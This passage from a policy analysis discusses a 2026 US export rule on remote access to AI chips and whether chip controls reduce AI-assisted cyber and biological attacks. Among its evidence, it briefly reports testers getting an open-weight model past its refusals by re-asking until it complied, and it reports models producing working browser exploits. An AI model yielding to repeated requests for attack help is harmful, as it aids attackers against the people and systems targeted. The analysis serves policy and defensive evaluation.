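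Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese shopping and social media companies with customers abroad. It applies only if the computing is used exclusively for recommendations and the supplier reports details to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. An exporter will find exclusive use hard to verify, because the chips that rank videos can also train a chatbot. Katten also noticed that BIS contradicts itself in the rule's introduction, where it writes that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

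### Country licences and the end of the diffusion rule

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will review applications case by case and consider how well each government enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

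American companies are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports each month on what it shipped and to whom. Microsoft can therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, because US authorities can more easily investigate a company headquartered in the United States. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors. § 744.24 still applies to them if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

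The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. BIS generally presumes approval for advanced chips going there, and exporters need no licence if the recipient and all the users are on a pre-approved list. BIS had already eased its controls in July. In 2023 it had required licences for exports to the Emirates because of diversion, so the better terms reflect a change in Washington's relationship with the country as well as a judgement about risk.

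BIS has also tightened its rules for chip factories. It presumes that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and it has now removed some of the ways to do so when the designer comes from a country of concern. This is meant to stop Chinese designers from having chips made abroad through other companies. In 2024, TSMC reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The changes may also hurt Israeli designers. Holland & Knight notes that they cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

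BIS also formally repealed the unenforced diffusion rule without replacing its control on exporting model weights. A Chinese developer now needs permission to rent a large cluster in Malaysia, but if it has already trained a model there, no rule on exporting weights prevents it from copying them to China.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS wrote in its summary that it wanted to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In particular, it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on physical shipments.

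The summary and press release, BIS's main public explanation of the new rule, do not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. BIS cited both in January 2025 to justify the diffusion rule. Over the next 22 months, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, OpenAI declared a model "Critical" for cyber ability and several governments reported AI-assisted attacks, so BIS had far more evidence of cyber misuse than when it wrote the earlier rule.

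The design of § 744.24 also fits the state-rivalry argument, because whether the rule applies depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A Brazilian extortion group with no link to China or another listed country could rent 5,000 H100s from a French data centre without coming under it. The recommender exemption fits the argument too, since ranking products does little for a rival's military.

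### Whether BIS had the power

BIS regulates exports of goods, software and technology, but selling computing time is a service. WilmerHale observes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

BIS's best answer is that it has controlled the chips and not the service. The regulations already define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. On that basis, a Malaysian data centre that switches its Nvidia servers from local customers to a Chinese one has transferred the servers, even if they stay where they are. This argument is strongest for new shipments of chips and weaker for a data centre that has owned its chips for years and merely signs a new customer.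 The 2018 Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies.

BIS also wrote that an older provision, which restricts exports "for an entity" from China, had always covered a data centre if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had read the provision more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable". If a company built a data centre in Johor in 2024 and leased all of it to a Chinese internet company, relying on BIS's published statement that renting was not covered, the supplier may have broken the law by BIS's current reading.

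Congress could remove the doubt about future cases by passing the Remote Access Security Act. In doing so, Congress would also openly decide whether export law should govern remote services in general, an issue that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised but did not settle.

### Reactions and timing

Lawmakers were angriest at Nvidia and the Commerce Department. On 5 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for Jensen Huang to appear at a closed briefing, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. After Nvidia reinstated Huang, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called the decision irresponsible and promised that Congress would investigate the company and the administration.

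The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such records could help BIS, since an operator that imported 10,000 chips but uses enough electricity for only 3,000 may have diverted the rest. Governments also have a reason to cooperate, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing under US export controls.

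The cost to companies will depend mostly on how BIS handles licences. Katten advises data centres to track the computing power they allocate to each customer, and lenders to check export compliance before they finance a project. Large operators already have staff for this work. A smaller company that rents chips through brokers may not know who its final customers are, and could lose its supply of new chips for that reason alone.

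The rule came out as Trump began a trip to China, and it took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the two governments had agreed in September to hold talks on AI and, according to the American side, to set up a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Washington was tightening its controls on Chinese AI developers while asking Beijing to help manage AI's dangers. The two policies are compatible, since rivals have often held arms-control talks while competing, but Chinese officials have less reason to share information about an accident if they expect Washington to use it to justify further restrictions.

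The timing has two possible explanations. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with, as when he traded H20 licences for rare earth magnets. Or the administration may have needed to look firm after the Megaspeed reports. In its press release, BIS unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The Treasury secretary had led trade talks with China in 2025, which fits the bargaining explanation. But the order may also have come from outside the Commerce Department because the White House had lost patience with the department.

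Case-by-case review lets officials approve most applications if relations with Beijing improve, or refuse them if relations worsen, without changing the rule. BIS's decisions on the applications due by 17 February 2027 will be the first real evidence of how strict the rule is.

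## Whether chip controls reduce the cyber and biological risks

Anyone who defends chip controls as protection against AI-assisted attacks relies on five claims:

1. A model needs a great deal of computing power to reach dangerous abilities.
2. The controls leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have.
3. The shortage delays or limits Chinese models.
4. The delay makes a serious cyber or biological attack less likely.
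5. The benefit is worth more than the controls cost.

The state-rivalry argument does not depend on the claim about attacks, because a weaker Chinese AI industry is itself the result its supporters want. The misuse argument depends on all five claims, but each can be partly true, so a weakness in one may reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

### Computing power and dangerous abilities

The first developer to reach a new level of ability usually needs an enormous amount of computing power, but later developers can reach the same level with much less. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, close to what DeepSeek used to train V3.

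Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, show the same decline in real models. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scored 126 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a quarter as many. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 could complete a run of that size in under three months if they did useful work 40 per cent of the time. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147, although Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5's.

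Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Small models tend to store fewer facts than large ones with similar test scores, so they may be less useful for specialised work in biology.

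Supporters of controls reply that a large campaign takes more than one copy of a model, and that anyone who wants thousands of agents working at once still needs chips. This is true for a government that wants to attack hundreds of organisations or have agents do its AI research, but it matters much less for a criminal group. AISI's price for one attempt on its simulated company network with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is $46. A thousand attempts would therefore cost $46,000, which a successful extortion gang could easily afford. With the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, they would cost about $1,200.

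Falling training costs weaken the case for chip controls more in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies fix flaws, so many of the flaws found by an attacker whose model is a year behind the defenders' will already have been fixed. But a method for making a known virus keeps working. If a 2026 model can help someone follow that method, an equally capable model will still be dangerous in 2029, when far more people can afford to train one. Biological design tools such as Evo 2 already need only a small fraction of the computing power of a frontier chat model.

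### How much computing power China has

By the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, by Epoch AI's count. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the country's total, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. With those included, China's total would be about two million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI alone at 1.7 million in 2025.

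Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The real gap between the two companies is probably larger, because these figures compare the chips' specifications and Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

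The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before BIS restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half of the total use a slower kind. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

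The equipment controls limit the quality of the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei. SMIC has no EUV machines, so its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. SMIC has more than enough capacity for Huawei's processors. In a 2025 forecast that it called conservative, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of processors. The number it can finish is therefore limited by the memory controls.

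Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, also supplies China and aims to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to the market research company TrendForce. These would add to the national total, but Cambricon and Huawei compete for the same Chinese memory.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, reached a similar result with different assumptions. He calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire is a committed defender of the controls, but the later Epoch AI estimate is close to his.

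These numbers show a shortage but not how much of it the controls caused. A rough estimate can be made from what China would have bought without them. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers took a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get about 4.6 million H100 equivalents, more than five times what Huawei will make. The true figure could be much lower, because Nvidia's old Chinese revenue included gaming cards and Beijing now discourages purchases.

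The effect of the controls is harder to isolate after 2025 because Beijing has also been blocking chips. In November 2026, the Chinese government was keeping out 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Together they had about two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. McGuire thinks such refusals are a negotiating tactic. If so, Beijing would accept the chips once it got better terms, and American limits would again determine how much computing power China has.

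### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly described computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, said the gap with the United States might be "actually widening".

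Companies' behaviour is better evidence of a chip shortage than their executives' complaints, since a shortage excuses weak results and supports requests for government help. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but the team could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI reports. DeepSeek has had more success with inference. It runs its V4 model on Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

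### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure a lag as the time since the best model in the world had the follower's current score. The results depend on which models and abilities they compare.

| Models and ability compared | Period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general ability (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
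| Open-weight models, cyber tasks (AISI) | releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a fair guide to China's position. The gap AISI found may not stay that narrow, because AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the large improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match those two. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

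If Chinese companies are only a few months behind, that does not by itself show that the controls failed. Critics can fairly ask what the United States has gained, but the answer depends on how large the lag would have been without the controls. Chinese companies have talented researchers and plenty of electricity, so with unlimited chips they might have been level or ahead.

A lag in months can also understate how long catching up will take. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which most studies report, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose the leader improves by one step a month, and the follower is four steps behind and improves by half a step a month. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago, so the backward-looking gap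 is four months, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measure also does not capture how much AI work a company can do. A company can concentrate its scarce chips on one impressive model and then be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments. And the controls took years to have their full effect, because Chinese developers still had H800s they had bought legally, stocks of foreign memory, and processors that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the rules.

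These replies are too convenient if supporters count any lag as a success. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively attributes the steady lag to a computing gap that has not changed much, and considers the ability gap unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years. That explanation suggests a fairer test. If Chinese developers stay four months behind while their share of the world's computing power falls sharply, the controls will look much less effective than their supporters claim.

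For the misuse argument, the size of the lag matters less than what the models can already do.

### Learning from American models' answers

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a rival's model, helps explain how Chinese companies with few chips stay close to their US competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

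A developer can give a model much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability by training it on a fairly small number of R1's answers, about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. Epoch estimates, from patchy evidence, that training on another model's answers can reduce the computing power needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

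Models trained on another model's answers are imperfect copies of it. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Copies may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. For a model to handle unfamiliar tasks, its developer still has to train it by trial and error, which takes chips.

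A ban on chip sales cannot stop distillation, because the answers used for training are produced on the American company's own chips. If anything, the ban makes distillation more attractive by making the alternative more expensive. American developers can look for suspicious accounts, but distillers buy the same service as ordinary customers. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods. At 2,000 tokens an answer, that would yield about 200 million tokens, so the attempt Google noticed may have been fairly small.

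Restricted releases are a better obstacle to copying, because people cannot copy answers from a model they cannot use. This gives developers another reason to limit access to models such as Mythos 5, but it delays copying only until they sell an equally capable model to the public.

### Which attackers a chip ban affects

The ban affects the Chinese state most directly, because it reduces the number of chips available to its armed forces and intelligence services. But officials can put their own projects first. If China has two million H100 equivalents, a hacking unit that wants a thousand needs 0.05% of them, and a state biological weapons programme could manage with a few dozen. The shortage would mainly restrict the government if it wanted to train its own frontier model or run agents on a national scale.

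Private contractors do some of the Chinese state's hacking. Files leaked in 2024 from one contractor, i-Soon, showed that it sold its services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A small contractor has lower priority than the army for scarce chips, but it also needs fewer, and it can use a foreign model through a false account, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. The ban may raise such a firm's costs without preventing its attacks.

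Criminals, terrorists and lone individuals outside China face no restriction on chips. The ban can affect them only if it makes Chinese companies publish fewer open-weight models, or publish them later. These models are useful to attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

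The safeguards on open-weight models give little protection, even before anyone removes them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. In biology, the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models gives some reason to doubt that beginners would gain much from a model's help, but it did not test trained people or newer models.

How much the ban delays open-weight models depends partly on developers outside China. If a Chinese release comes six months late but an American company publishes an equally capable open-weight model in the meantime, attackers can use that one instead. This has been a limited problem so far. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, well below the 152 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached in April 2026.

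The chip shortage could even encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of customers can still win users by letting other companies run its model. With more chips, it might keep its best model private and charge for access. Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases, though nobody has shown that its chip supply was the reason. If the shortage does strongly encourage publication, looser controls would give Chinese companies better models, but criminals might have access to fewer of them.

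If chip controls do delay open models, the delay helps only organizations that use it to fix their systems. Suppose the controls lengthen the lag between closed and open models from three months to six. A software company that needs five months to fix its products would no longer be exposed for two months, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers would still be exposed for 18 months instead of 21. No study has measured how much of the actual lag comes from chip controls, so the three extra months assumed here may overstate their effect.

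### Preparing for spread or trying to prevent it

Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. Once a leading developer reaches a new ability, she wrote, the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly that containing it requires ever more intrusive control over computers and research. She proposed that governments and companies use the period before the ability spreads, an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen their defences. For a model that helps with biology, they could screen DNA orders and improve outbreak detection.

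Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to nonproliferation more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that if only a few companies controlled powerful AI, those companies would become single points of failure, and that keeping models from the public also keeps them from defenders. They would put most protection where attacks do damage. Email providers, for example, can block phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

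Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the opposite case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt chaired the commission that recommended chipmaking controls in 2021; and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that in some fields defence cannot keep up with attack. A new pathogen can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine, and power stations and water systems run old software that operators rarely replace. They therefore want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on what models will do.

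The same disagreement appears in arguments over open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

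The two sides are closer on timing than their slogans suggest. Toner's buffer is more useful the longer it lasts, and chip controls might lengthen it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend better defences. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a society can prepare fast enough, which probably depends on the threat. Preparation has a good chance of working against cyber threats, because software companies can repair a browser in weeks. It has less chance against an engineered virus, although checks on laboratories and DNA suppliers are a kind of nonproliferation that doesn't depend on chips.

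The nonproliferation argument only weakly supports the current US controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors everywhere, which a ban aimed mainly at China cannot do. Barnett goes further and wants governments to prepare to prohibit training above a set level, with large groups of chips kept in monitored data centres and inspectors checking each country's compliance. He argues that stopping a dangerous model's training is much easier than containing the model afterwards, since nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Both plans would work best if China helped enforce them.

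### What the controls cost

No one has reliably estimated the dollar value of reducing misuse. If the controls cost the United States $10 billion a year and an AI-assisted attack would cost $1 trillion, they would break even by reducing the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. For a pandemic costing $10 trillion, a tenth of a point would be enough. Even that is a lot to expect from delaying models by a few months, since an attacker needs more than a model. Supporters who also count the military benefit can accept a much smaller reduction.

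American companies bear the most visible cost. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement for the H20 would reduce its sales in the following quarter by about $8 billion. In 2024 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that US export controls on Chinese customers, not just those on chips, had cost affected American suppliers $130 billion in market value. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026.

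Defenders of the controls answer that Nvidia loses little as long as it can sell nearly all its chips elsewhere. But smaller suppliers of equipment and materials may have no other buyer of the same size. Repealing the controls might not restore the lost sales, because Beijing now steers its companies towards Chinese products.

Pushing China towards self-sufficiency may be the controls' greater drawback in the long run. Epoch AI describes how Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips could switch to Huawei's, find faults in its software and help to fix them, making other developers more willing to switch. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei's engineers could prepare, but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Demand for V4 then helped push up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware.

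McGuire answers that Huawei is falling further behind. Under its published plans, its first new chips of 2026 would have less processing power than its best chip of 2025. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If McGuire and Epoch AI are right, the controls will be useful for several years before Chinese production makes them irrelevant. After that, Washington would have little say over who uses Chinese-made chips, in China or elsewhere, and could not set conditions on customers or military use.

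Beijing has also retaliated, restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony soon after American chip controls. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in October Beijing announced much wider licensing of rare earth exports. Within weeks, each government agreed to suspend its measure for a year. Retaliation had therefore persuaded Washington to suspend an export control, as well as raising prices.

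Defenders of the chip controls can point out that China would restrict mineral exports in any serious trade dispute. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths in response to American tariffs, not to chip controls. Abandoning the controls would remove one cause of retaliation but leave American manufacturers just as dependent on Chinese suppliers.

The effect on safety cooperation is harder to see, but the controls did not stop the two governments from talking. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue announced in September 2026 also began while the controls were in force.

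But these agreements asked little of either side. Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists would require more, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. A Chinese ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level of cyber or biological ability would hinder such attackers more than a further cut in chip sales would. China has its own reasons to consider a ban, since extortion gangs and epidemics would harm it too. It has less reason to impose one at Washington's request while American officials say the purpose of their policy is to slow Chinese AI.
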